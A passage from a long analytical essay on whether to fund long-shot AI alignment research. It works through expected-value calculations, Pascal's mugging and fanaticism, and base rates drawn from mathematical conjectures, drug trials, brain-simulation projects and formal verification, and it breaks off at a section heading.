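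None of this shows that the money is reaching unusual work. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, estimates that about 15 full-time staff do AE Studio's style of work. A long shot may still be neglected in a well-funded field, but what it lacks may then be the attention of someone able to judge it, rather than money. The fifth premise is a comparison, so supporting it requires numbers.

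### The value as a product

A long shot reduces risk only if several things go right in turn, so its expected value is mostly a product:

**Value = P(technical success) × P(in time, given success) × P(adopted, given both) × reduction in risk + partial payoffs − harms**

"In time" means before the deadline, the last date when a result can still affect how developers build the first dangerously capable AI systems. Partial payoffs are any good the work does without fully succeeding, and harms are any ways it makes a catastrophe more likely.

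A hypothetical programme costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of technical success. If it succeeds, there is a 20% chance that the result comes in time, and if it does, a 30% chance that the leading developers adopt it. Adoption would lower the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Leaving aside the last two terms, the value is 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 10 = 0.03 percentage points, or 3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). That is 30 basis points per billion dollars, or about $33 million per basis point.

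Because the factors are multiplied, it makes no difference to the answer which one is wrong:

| Change to the invented example | Basis points per $1 billion | Cost of one basis point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | $33 million |
| Any one factor halved | 15 | $67 million |
| Any one factor cut tenfold | 3 | $333 million |
| All four factors halved | 1.9 | $533 million |
| Any two factors cut tenfold | 0.3 | $3.3 billion |
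| All four factors cut tenfold | 0.003 | $333 billion |

Some factors could raise the estimate more than others. A 30% chance of adoption can only slightly more than triple, even if adoption becomes certain, whereas a 5% chance of technical success could in principle rise twentyfold. Any of the factors could lower the estimate arbitrarily close to zero.

Expected harms stay the same when the main product shrinks. Suppose the programme also has a 2% chance of raising the risk by one percentage point, perhaps by giving developers false confidence. That adds 2 basis points of expected risk. If the main product is 3 basis points and partial payoffs are worth another half a basis point, the net reduction in risk is 1.5 basis points. If one of the main factors turns out to be ten times too high, the net reduction falls to −1.2, and the programme does more harm than good on average.

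The research organisation Rethink Priorities allowed for possible harm in a 2023 analysis of twelve hypothetical projects costing $100 million each. Two of them have nearly the same expected value, about 7 basis points per billion dollars. The first is a fairly safe bet, with a 90% chance of having some effect and a 90% chance that any effect is good. The second is more like a long shot, with only a 20% chance of having any effect and a 45% chance that any effect is bad, but it reduces risk about ten times as much if it works. When Rethink Priorities assumed a funder who was even slightly averse to making no difference or doing harm, the second project became worse than doing nothing. The first remained better than doing nothing under a small to moderate amount of such aversion.

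The same analysis suggests that the figure assumed for the invented programme is generous. Rethink Priorities considered projects worth 0.2 to 7.2 basis points per billion dollars at least possible, and projects worth 55 or more implausible. The programme's figure of 30 falls between the two ranges.

### Factors that move together

The deadline affects several of these probabilities at once, so estimating each one separately and multiplying them gives the wrong answer. If dangerous AI is still decades away, researchers have more time to solve the problem, a solution is more likely to arrive before the deadline, and developers have longer to adopt it.

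The table splits the invented example into two equally likely worlds:

| | Early deadline | Late deadline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical success | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| In time, given success | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Adopted, given both | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| All three | 0.01% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

Multiplying the averages of the first three rows gives 0.3%, as before, but the true chance that all three happen is 0.7%. The programme is therefore worth about 7 basis points, more than twice the original estimate. Over 99% of that value comes from the late world, so the case for the grant depends almost entirely on the deadline being late.

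The formula is sound if each probability is conditional on the earlier events. Technical success is evidence of a late deadline and should raise the probability of a late deadline from 50% to 80%. The chance that the work is in time, given that it succeeds, is then 29% rather than 20%.

Correlation can also lower the estimated value. A late deadline gives everyone else more time too, so there may be less risk left for the long shot to remove. If adoption lowers the risk by 16 percentage points in the early world and 4 in the late one, the average is still 10, but the programme's value falls back to about 2.9 basis points. A funder who accounts for only one of these effects could get a less accurate estimate than one who ignores both.

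### Average and marginal value

Dividing a programme's total value by its cost gives the average value of a dollar. But a grant adds only the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, which can be much less per dollar than the average.

One reason is diminishing returns. Suppose the invented $100 million programme is working on a problem that researchers might have solved for as little as $1 million. Going from $1 million to $100 million takes between six and seven doublings, and in Cotton-Barratt's model each doubling adds the same chance of success. The last one costs $50 million, half the budget, and adds about 15% of the total chance. A funder who paid for that half and valued it at the programme's average chance of success per dollar would overestimate its value more than threefold.

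There is some evidence that each doubling of research spending buys about the same amount of progress. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while spending has grown exponentially, which fits this pattern. He also says that returns may be better than this when a field is very new, as most long-shot agendas are. Some programmes need a large outlay before they can produce anything. For example, half the equipment for mapping a human brain may be nearly useless, in which case the last dollars spent are worth more than the average.

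The other reason is that somebody else may do the work later. Cotton-Barratt argues that average value would be the right measure only if research that a funder declined could never happen, but usually a grant just brings the result forward. If a grant makes a solution arrive two years sooner, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the next 20 years, the grant determines whether the solution arrives in time in only 10% of cases. The gain could be larger for a very neglected agenda, because without the grant the work might not happen before the deadline.

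### Too many steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has described a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a forecaster makes almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. People are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 100%, so each extra stage lowers the overall estimate, and a sceptic will be tempted to add more.

The invented programme had a 30% chance of adoption. A critic might break adoption into five steps in which developers hear of the result, believe it, can afford it, build it into their systems, and keep it there. If the critic guesses 50% for each step, the chance of adoption falls to about 3% and the programme's value to about a tenth of what it was, even though nobody has learned anything new. Each step would need a probability of about 79% to give the original 30%.

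Yudkowsky also complains that people overlook alternative routes to the same result, and that they don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages having succeeded. One of his examples was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he saw no serious alternative route. He admitted that his first version had so many "other" categories that these alone gave a 75% chance of failure. But he still recommends the method, because it makes people think through each step and because businesses use it fairly successfully to predict how many potential customers will buy.

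However, businesses can check each step against past customers, and a funder of alignment research has nothing similar. The sensible compromise is to use a few broad factors and estimate the overall chance separately as a check. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which funders also need to watch for. An advocate who lists ten independent ways an agenda might help, and gives each a modest 5% chance, has claimed a 40% chance that at least one will work.

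### Comparison with other uses of the money

Even a perfect estimate of one agenda's value could not show that a funder should support it. NunoSempere illustrates this with good headphones, which he once calculated were worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him in productivity and mental health. Paying $6,000 would still have been foolish, because he could buy excellent ones for under $500. Similarly, preventing a catastrophe may be worth an enormous sum, but a funder should still look for the cheapest way to do it.

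The choice therefore depends on what else the money could buy. According to Rethink Priorities, a project that removes 1.5 basis points per billion dollars does about ten times as much good as bed nets against malaria, even counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. The invented programme still removes more than 1.5 basis points per billion dollars when all four factors are halved. But NunoSempere's median estimate for ordinary technical safety research is $26.7 million per basis point, or about 37 basis points per billion dollars. That is slightly better than the original programme and about twenty times better than the halved one. So a long shot could be a far better use of money than bed nets and still a poor choice for someone who could fund ordinary safety research instead.

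This is the most serious objection to the fifth premise, especially now that ordinary safety researchers have so much to experiment on. The reply is that ordinary research has diminishing returns too. NunoSempere warns that if a billionaire funded all the plausible technical safety work, his benchmark would need to be updated or discarded. He wrote the analysis years before he published it, and the field has received much more money since. If the best ordinary projects already have enough, the next dollar may do more in a neglected long shot, even though the average long shot is worse.

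### How far to trust the estimates

Some people think rough estimates are good enough to act on. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. That is 0.1 basis points, 1/300 of the reduction expected from the invented programme for the same money, but they regard it as high enough to take seriously. They were writing about AI risk in general, not about long shots. When Rethink Priorities launched a fund based on explicit models in 2026, it argued that people who avoid models still rely on assumptions, which are harder to inspect and probably no more accurate. Coefficient Giving takes a looser approach, often working from a grant's best and worst plausible results instead of a full set of probabilities, and it requires a minimum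 expected return.

Others doubt that the numbers mean much. In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%...* (2021), a forum discussion among effective altruists, answers for reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) ranged from about $100 million to tens of billions of dollars. Part of the spread arose because some people gave the value of a basis point and others the price at which funders might buy one. But the person who asked also described his own answer as "very fragile", and later worried that too many decisions would come to depend on it. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* says that researchers who lack confidence in any particular scenario can't have much confidence in any particular estimate of the value of reducing existential risk.

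The inputs to NunoSempere's benchmark put the cost of a basis point from ordinary safety research anywhere between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion, a range of almost 700 to one. His median also implies that ordinary research is about five times as productive as the best project that Rethink Priorities considered possible. The difference between $27 million for ordinary research and $33 million for the invented long shot is therefore meaningless.

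The estimates are more useful for ruling projects out. NunoSempere calculates that even a humanity-wide project, employing tens of millions of people for decades, would pay roughly $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything that costs more. The invented programme passes this test easily, but fails if two of its factors are ten times too high. A funder can't say whether it beats ordinary research, but can investigate the two factors most likely to be that wrong before spending $100 million.

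## How a long shot differs from Pascal's mugging

The invented $100 million programme had only a 0.3% chance of producing a result that worked, came in time and won over developers. Its supporters would say that even 3 basis points matter when the stakes are this high. A sceptic might object that this reasoning can justify almost anything, because a big enough payoff can make up for any odds. The standard example of this problem is a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging.

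### The thought experiment

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. Each extra arrow makes the number much larger. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of that many threes.

The story is almost certainly false, but Yudkowsky saw that its low probability doesn't offset the number of deaths threatened. Under a common formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes half as likely with each extra bit of computer code needed to describe it. Writing 3^^^^3 takes very little code, so the mugger can threaten vastly more deaths while barely lowering the story's probability. Anyone who decides by multiplying probability by stakes must then pay. Yudkowsky would sooner have questioned his understanding of rationality than paid, but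 he could not name the rule that justified refusing.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) tells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do so at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, and Pascal gives up the wallet. The mugger's promised reward is finite, unlike the one in the real Pascal's argument that a chance of eternal life in heaven justifies religious belief. Many critics blame the infinite reward for that argument's odd results.

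According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on Pascal's mugging, people sometimes misapply the term to any high-stakes case, whatever the odds.

### Fanaticism

The view that gets Pascal into trouble is called fanaticism. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as follows:

For any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that an ε chance of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain.

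Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit must accept fanaticism, the view that any probability ε of gaining a value V, however small, is better than a guaranteed value v if V is large enough. Any V greater than v/ε is large enough. If ε is one in a billion and v is one life saved, V can be anything over a billion lives. A fanatic would still save one person for certain rather than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a thousand, but can't reject a gamble for its odds alone.

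In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bed nets that will certainly save one life or on speculative research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. It has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

### The chain of small trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows with another story that fanaticism is hard to avoid. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After n trades, the ticket is worth 10ⁿ years with probability 0.999ⁿ.

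| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 followed by 100 zeros | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | 37% |
| 3,910 | 1 followed by 3,910 zeros | 2% |
| 13,809 | 1 followed by 13,809 zeros | 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade makes the prize ten times bigger and the chance of winning only 0.1% smaller, so each looks like a good deal. But a man who accepts them all gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

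Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond. The first is to accept fanaticism, or a nearly identical view they call recklessness. The second is timidity, which means refusing at least one of the trades no matter how much the devil improves the prize. The third is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers or on the prize being years of life.

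Tomi Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of the first two mistakes. It would be timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark because you have a lottery ticket. These cases are easy to judge because they are so far apart, but the chain between them has no natural break, and both a 2% chance and a one-in-a-million chance lie along it.

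### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism. He gives little weight to the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

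He concedes that the chain of trades is not decisive, since someone could refuse one of the trades and accept the oddity. He therefore adds a dilemma. People who reject fanaticism must either rank some gambles differently when every payoff is multiplied by the same amount, or let an imperceptible difference in probability outweigh an astronomical difference in value.

His final argument concerns the Indus Valley, home to a Bronze Age civilisation that historians know little about. Suppose someone prefers saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of lives. They also want the total value of everything that ever happens to be as high as possible, and are very unsure how much value the Indus Valley contributed. Saving one life for certain raises the total to a given level only if the total would otherwise fall short by less than one life. The gamble can do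 so in one in a million of all the cases where the total would fall short. If the uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, the gamble is more likely to reach any given level, so it must be the better option.

But if this person learned exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, they would go back to preferring the certain life, whatever the answer was. So they must choose the gamble now, knowing that enough archaeology would change their mind. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

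Wilkinson cites earlier work by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who argues that our uncertainty about how many inhabited planets exist has roughly the shape the argument requires. If so, people should in practice accept many gambles with odds down to at least one in a billion, even if fanaticism is false. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney goes further and argues that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality.

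Fanatics face similar problems. Beckstead and Thomas discuss the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever. Its expected value is infinite, so a fanatic ranks it above any prize it can pay. Given two independent gambles of this kind, a fanatic has no reason to prefer either. But once one has been played, the fanatic would rather have the other, whatever the first one paid. Anyone could predict this change of mind too, so the Indus Valley argument looks less decisive than Wilkinson suggests.

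Beckstead and Thomas find all three responses unpalatable. They add that people who handle uncertainty about moral theories by maximising expected utility become fanatical if they give any credence to a fanatical theory.

### Ways to refuse the mugger

The simplest way to refuse the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defended it in 2019. One of Monton's arguments is that people have only one short life, so they will never face enough billion-to-one gambles for a rare win to make up for the losses.

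This rule gives different results depending on how finely someone describes the outcomes. A coin toss for ten happy years has a 50% chance of success, but those years could go in countless ways, each less likely than any threshold. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the extreme tails of a gamble instead of single outcomes. Even then, a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that falls just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating one life that falls just above it. The rule also still allows objectionable gambles. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a big enough prize is still better than any certain good.

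The philosopher Nick Smith offers another defence of thresholds. He argues that decision rules must tolerate small errors because nobody can calculate every probability exactly. Wilkinson replies that the threshold would then need its own margin of error, that margin would need another, and so on until people could ignore everything.

Another way to avoid Pascal's mugging is to put a ceiling on value, so that past some point the mugger can't offer anything much better. But a ceiling also distorts gambles with ordinary odds. Suppose 10 billion happy years would bring someone very close to the ceiling. One coin toss gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra second can outweigh all the extra years. A ceiling on the value of the whole world has even stranger results. If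 enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value.

The response closest to common sense is to believe the mugger less as he promises more. Bostrom's Pascal does this early on, when he puts the chance of getting back ten times his money at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of getting back 2,000 times at much less. Baumann (2009) notes in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objects to this. If Pascal's confidence always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, no promise would be large enough to persuade him.

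The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more systematic version, which the encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* calls the "leverage penalty". It lowers the probability of any claim that one person can affect a vast number of others. Yudkowsky objects that a strict penalty would make people go on disbelieving such a claim even after seeing overwhelming evidence for it. This is a serious problem for alignment, because people working on AI today may be in an unusual position to affect many others, and a strict penalty would rule out that possibility before anyone had examined the evidence.

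Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, presents a milder form of distrust. In it, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. A funder can do this by moving an estimate closer to what similar projects have achieved.

### Telling a long shot from a mugging

A funder can leave the paradox unsolved if the case for a long shot doesn't rely on fanaticism. To check whether it does, consider a hypothetical agenda that costs $100 million and has a 2% chance of technical success. If the other factors are the same as in the earlier programme, the agenda has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of preventing a catastrophe. A single $5,000 grant that raises the agenda's chance of technical success by one in a million has about a 1 in 170 million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

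The grant's odds are much worse than "2%" suggests, but they are still about 60 million times better than the 1 in 10 quadrillion chance Pascal gives the mugger of keeping his promise.

The two cases also differ in what is improbable. The mugger almost certainly has no extra days of life to give Pascal. With AI, a catastrophe and a safe outcome may both be fairly likely, and only the chance that this grant decides between them is tiny. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the grant lowers it to 19.9999994%. A rule that ignores improbable outcomes would dismiss the mugger's promise but would not obviously dismiss the grant, since neither AI outcome is improbable.

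A long shot also differs from Pascal's mugging in why anyone believes the estimate. Pascal gives the mugger a chance only because he cannot rule the story out, but he also cannot rule out the opposite, that the mugger will punish anyone who pays. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that these possibilities don't quite cancel, since people keep their word more often than chance would predict, but nobody could say how large the remaining difference is. An alignment agenda should explain step by step how the money would lead to the result, so that critics can challenge each step, as Dickson did with the world models in guaranteed safe AI.

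But a plausible mechanism is not enough to distinguish a long shot from Pascal's mugging. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint, citing realistic ways in which everyday actions could, with an infinitesimal chance, affect the future of humanity. Almost any purchase has such a mechanism.

Evidence should therefore be able to move the estimate by a useful amount. If a proof technique that worked on small systems also worked on a large one, a funder might reasonably raise the estimate from 2% to 5%. If it kept failing, the funder might lower the estimate to 0.2% and stop funding the work. Beckstead and Thomas describe a future society with no such stopping point. Its members can build a utopia or look for a way to achieve infinite value, which is in fact impossible. If they accept fanaticism, they will probably spend nearly everything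 on the search, even as they grow more certain that it will fail.

The grant does worse on this test than the agenda. No experiment could show whether $5,000 had raised the chance of success by one in a million or one in ten million. The estimate for the grant comes from dividing the agenda's chance of success by its budget, so it can be no more reliable than the estimate for the whole agenda.

Another test is to count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, so that an advocate can't make up for poor odds by counting trillions of future lives. The table assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone. It uses the odds from Bostrom's story for Yudkowsky's mugger and invented figures for the pint.

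| | Cost | Chance of saving everyone | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's mugger | $5 | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 0.0000008 | $6.25 million |
| Balfour's pint | $5 | 1 in a quadrillion | 0.000008 | $625,000 |
| The agenda | $100 million | 1 in 8,300 | 960,000 | $104 |
| The grant | $5,000 | 1 in 170 million | 48 | $104 |

Wilkinson quotes a 2019 estimate from GiveWell that bed nets prevent a child's death for about $3,710. On these assumptions, the agenda and the grant look much better than bed nets even without counting future generations, while the mugger and the pint look far worse. This doesn't show that the agenda or the grant would beat ordinary safety research. The test also depends on a believable starting probability. Someone who gave the mugger a one-in-a-trillion chance would calculate a cost of $625 per life and would have to pay him. The cap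 therefore works only if we also demand a mechanism and evidence.

People also accept similar odds in ordinary life without being called fanatical. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry compares work on existential risk to voting, where a single ballot is very unlikely to decide the result. Most people who get vaccinated against a rare disease would never have caught it, and engineers inspect bridges even though very few collapse. But doctors and engineers can learn the odds from thousands of earlier cases, and even a voter has polls and past results. A funder of alignment research has much less to go on, so these comparisons support acting on low odds without making any particular estimate of them more believable.

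### The whole programme or the single grant

It takes 20,000 grants of $5,000 to pay for the agenda, and each adds one in a million to the total probability of 2%. The cost per life is the same whether a donor evaluates one grant or the whole agenda, so the choice doesn't matter to a donor who only maximises expected value. But a donor who ignores chances of making a difference below, say, 1 in 100,000 would pay for the whole agenda and refuse every individual grant.

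There is good reason to judge the programme as a whole. If 20,000 donors each refused to fund it because their own share was too small to matter, together they would turn down something they all thought worth doing. Wilkinson argues similarly against Monton that how well the world goes depends on many people's decisions, so maximising expected value can be a good policy for the group even if most of its members never see a result.

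The argument for judging the single grant is that the donor controls only that grant. If the other 19,999 grants will go ahead regardless, the donor's choice affects only what the last $5,000 adds. Wilkinson admits it is at least somewhat plausible that people should care about how much good they actually do, and not just whether they follow a sensible policy for the group. To a donor who cares about this, it matters that the grant will almost certainly prevent nothing, while $5,000 of bed nets would probably save a child.

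Grouping can also make a bad gamble look reasonable. The claim that some long shot will eventually succeed assumes they are independent. Fifty independent agendas with a 2% chance each would have a 64% chance of producing at least one technical success. But paying 10 quadrillion muggers would probably not find one real magician, because if magic doesn't exist, they are all lying. Alignment agendas fall in between, because they can fail for different technical reasons, but an early deadline would cause most of them to fail at once.

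A funder who can pay for the whole agenda can treat it as one decision. A small donor has to ask whether the agenda would be worth its full cost, and then what one more grant would change. If the agenda wouldn't be worth its full cost, dividing that cost into small grants doesn't help. If both answers are favourable, a shift in the odds of only one in a million is not a reason to refuse the grant.

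## How often ambitious research programmes succeed

Whether an agenda is worth its full cost depends heavily on its chance of technical success, and the 2% and 5% used so far were invented. A less arbitrary starting point is a base rate, which is how often comparable past efforts (the reference class) succeeded. If 12 out of 100 similar programmes had reached their goals, a funder could start from 12% and adjust for whatever is unusual about the new one. In practice, the base rate can easily change by a factor of two or more depending on which efforts are included and what counts as success.

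### Mathematical conjectures

Theory-heavy alignment work probably resembles mathematics more than any other field. In 2014, the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when they were proposed and resolved, then updated the list in 2020. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that roughly half of the conjectures open today would still be open in a century. The estimate includes unresolved conjectures, counting them as having lasted at least until now.

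The curve that best fits the data has a half-life of 117 years. It implies that a conjecture has about a 6% chance of being resolved within ten years and an 11% chance within twenty. It also implies that age makes no difference, so a conjecture that has been open for 50 years has the same 6% chance in the next ten. Because the 6% already includes the ten-year limit, a funder who used it for an agenda with a ten-year deadline should not multiply it by a separate chance of finishing in time.

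The list contains only conjectures that people remember. Bergal suggests that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make mathematical progress look faster than it is. Especially hard problems may also become more famous, which would make progress look slower. Nobody knows which bias is larger. The data also end before language models began to help with proofs. Scientific American describes at least two cases in which a model, with little human input, proved something new about an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

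A bigger difference is that a conjecture is a precise statement, while researchers in agent foundations are still looking for the right statements to prove. The 6% doesn't account for that extra work.

### New drugs

Medicine has much better records, because companies generally have to register a trial before anyone knows the result. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) traced 41,040 industry-sponsored programmes between 2000 and 2015. It defined a programme as one drug tested against one disease, and success as getting from phase 1, the first trials in people, to regulatory approval.

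| Programmes counted | Share approved |
|---|---|
| All, following each programme | 13.8% |
| All, multiplying the success rates of the three phases | 6.9% |
| Only the lead disease for each drug | 21.6% |
| Cancer drugs | 3.4% |
| Vaccines against infectious disease | 33.4% |
| All that reached phase 3, the last stage of trials | 59.0% |

Two ways of counting the same drug development programmes give success rates of 13.8% and 6.9% because they treat missing records differently. If a drug appears in phases 1 and 3 but not in phase 2, Wong and colleagues assume it passed phase 2, while the older method leaves that success out. The rate for cancer drugs was also unstable, rising from 1.7% in 2012 to 8.3% in 2015.

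All these programmes began with a drug that was ready to give to people. Wong and colleagues say the often-quoted lower figure of 1% to 3% comes from counting from an earlier stage. Most of the alignment agendas are at that earlier stage too. Byrnes, for example, does not yet have a reward function that he would want anyone to test, so 13.8% would be a generous starting point for brain-like AGI safety.

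### Brain simulation and the Fifth Generation

Too few projects have attempted whole brain emulation to calculate a success rate, but there is one very expensive example. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 to simulate a rodent brain. Its founder, Henry Markram, later helped start the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013 with roughly €1 billion over ten years. Destexhe (2021), in *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain*, stresses that the two projects had very different scopes. He was a founding member of the Human Brain Project and objects to accounts that treat it as Markram's creation alone.

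Markram's original motto for the Human Brain Project was "Building a digital brain", but nobody built one. Schons (2025) reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that Blue Brain produced partial models of rat brains, including one with 4.2 million neurons, less than 10% of the total. In *Flagship Afterthoughts*, Frégnac (2023) credits the Human Brain Project with impressive atlases and simulations, and about 3,000 publications and technical reports, but finds the results disappointing for the money. He thinks the main ideas in brain science have largely stayed the same.

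Frégnac took part in the project's early phase and complains that it diluted existing smaller collaborations, so he is not a neutral judge. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* is much more favourable, and counts the atlas, a computing service for brain researchers and closer links between neuroscience and computer science as accomplishments. These are good results for a neuroscience programme, but the project failed as an attempt at whole brain emulation.

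The Human Brain Project may not have been a serious attempt to simulate a full human brain. Frégnac writes that most participants never expected to do so within ten years. The contract signed with the European Commission already differed from the winning proposal, with more emphasis on databases and computing. Managers then revised many of the goals, and the Commission often replaced the reviewers, so nobody applied the same standard throughout. The project also opened with 52 well-paid administrative posts, and its planned administrative budget was as large as its budget for theoretical neuroscience. Frégnac thinks a shortage of theory was one of the main reasons the project fell short.

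The same European competition also funded a project on the material graphene, with a similar budget over the same period. According to its final report, the project delivered 60% to 70% of the specific applications it had promised. Frégnac says it did better because it was run like an industrial project, with a technology that was ready to develop. Two projects are too few to give a useful base rate, but the comparison suggests that a large budget helps much more when the basic science is already there.

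In 1982, the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason by logical inference, with many processors working in parallel. The researchers built working machines, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that few people wanted the new ones. In a base rate, the project would count as a success if the measure were working prototypes, but probably as a failure if it were effects on the computer industry.

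### Formal verification

Some research related to guaranteed safe AI has a more encouraging record. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) concede in *The HACMS program* that formal methods failed for decades to deliver the software without exploitable bugs that their proponents had promised. That changed with systems such as seL4, a verified operating system core.

Klein (2009) describes the proof that seL4's code does what its specification requires. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the proof, it covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code. The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2. But about nine of the 20 person-years were spent on tools and general methods, and Klein expected that proving a similar kernel correct would take about six. Verifying the C code also uncovered 144 defects that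 had not been found in earlier use of the kernel, many of them serious enough to crash it or make it insecure.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly. The team later removed the need to trust the compiler. Extending the proofs to other processors has taken many more years. Heiser (2026) reported that a proof that seL4 stops programs from obtaining secrets on 64-bit Arm processors was still pending. The seL4 Foundation has since announced that proof.

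HACMS, a programme run by the American military research agency DARPA, tried to use such methods to protect whole vehicles from remote attacks. First, a team of professional hackers took control of a small quadcopter in flight. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. The hackers had six weeks and the full source code, but could not break in again. In a harder test, on both the quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter, they started with administrator access to one part of the onboard computer. They wrecked the quadcopter's camera software but could not affect its flight. DARPA says it later repeated the helicopter test in the air with two pilots on board.

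HACMS was a clear success, but Fisher and colleagues describe its limits. It excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. The most demanding methods could handle programs of only about 100,000 lines, and a proof held only if its assumptions were true. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, turned out to have bugs in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware.

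HACMS was also not much of a long shot when it began. seL4 and CompCert already existed, which Fisher and colleagues say was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund it. It looks more like a drug entering phase 3, where 59% succeed, than an untested compound. A machine that makes only DNA sequences on an approved list may be at a similar stage. A world model that can predict the effects of a superhuman AI's plans is at an earlier stage, so HACMS is weak evidence about its chances.

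### The records of funders

A funder might prefer to know how often other risk-taking funders, such as DARPA, succeed. DARPA's page on HACMS is a case study of a programme that went well. A collection of such pages could not give a success rate, because it would leave out the failures.

There is better evidence that patient funding helps. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funds scientists for long periods and tolerates early failure. In 2011, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared life scientists it supported with similarly accomplished scientists on standard government grants. The institute's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, but also more papers that did unusually badly. We would expect this pattern from hits-based reasoning, though writing a highly cited paper is far easier than solving alignment.

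For philanthropy, the forum post *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a direct test and eventually offered $2,000 to anyone who ran it. A volunteer would list the twenty largest foreign-aid funders from 1975 to 2000 and pick five that took big risks and five that preferred proven work. The organisers would then judge four grants from each without knowing which funder had made them. They expected this to take about 70 hours. But in August 2017 they reported that the project was not feasible as designed, because most large foundations had no public digital grant records, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000.

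Even if they had finished the study, it would have compared 40 selected large grants rather than counted every success and failure. So the 90% failure rate Karnofsky was willing to accept describes his tolerance for risk, not a measured result.

### Combining a base rate with an estimate

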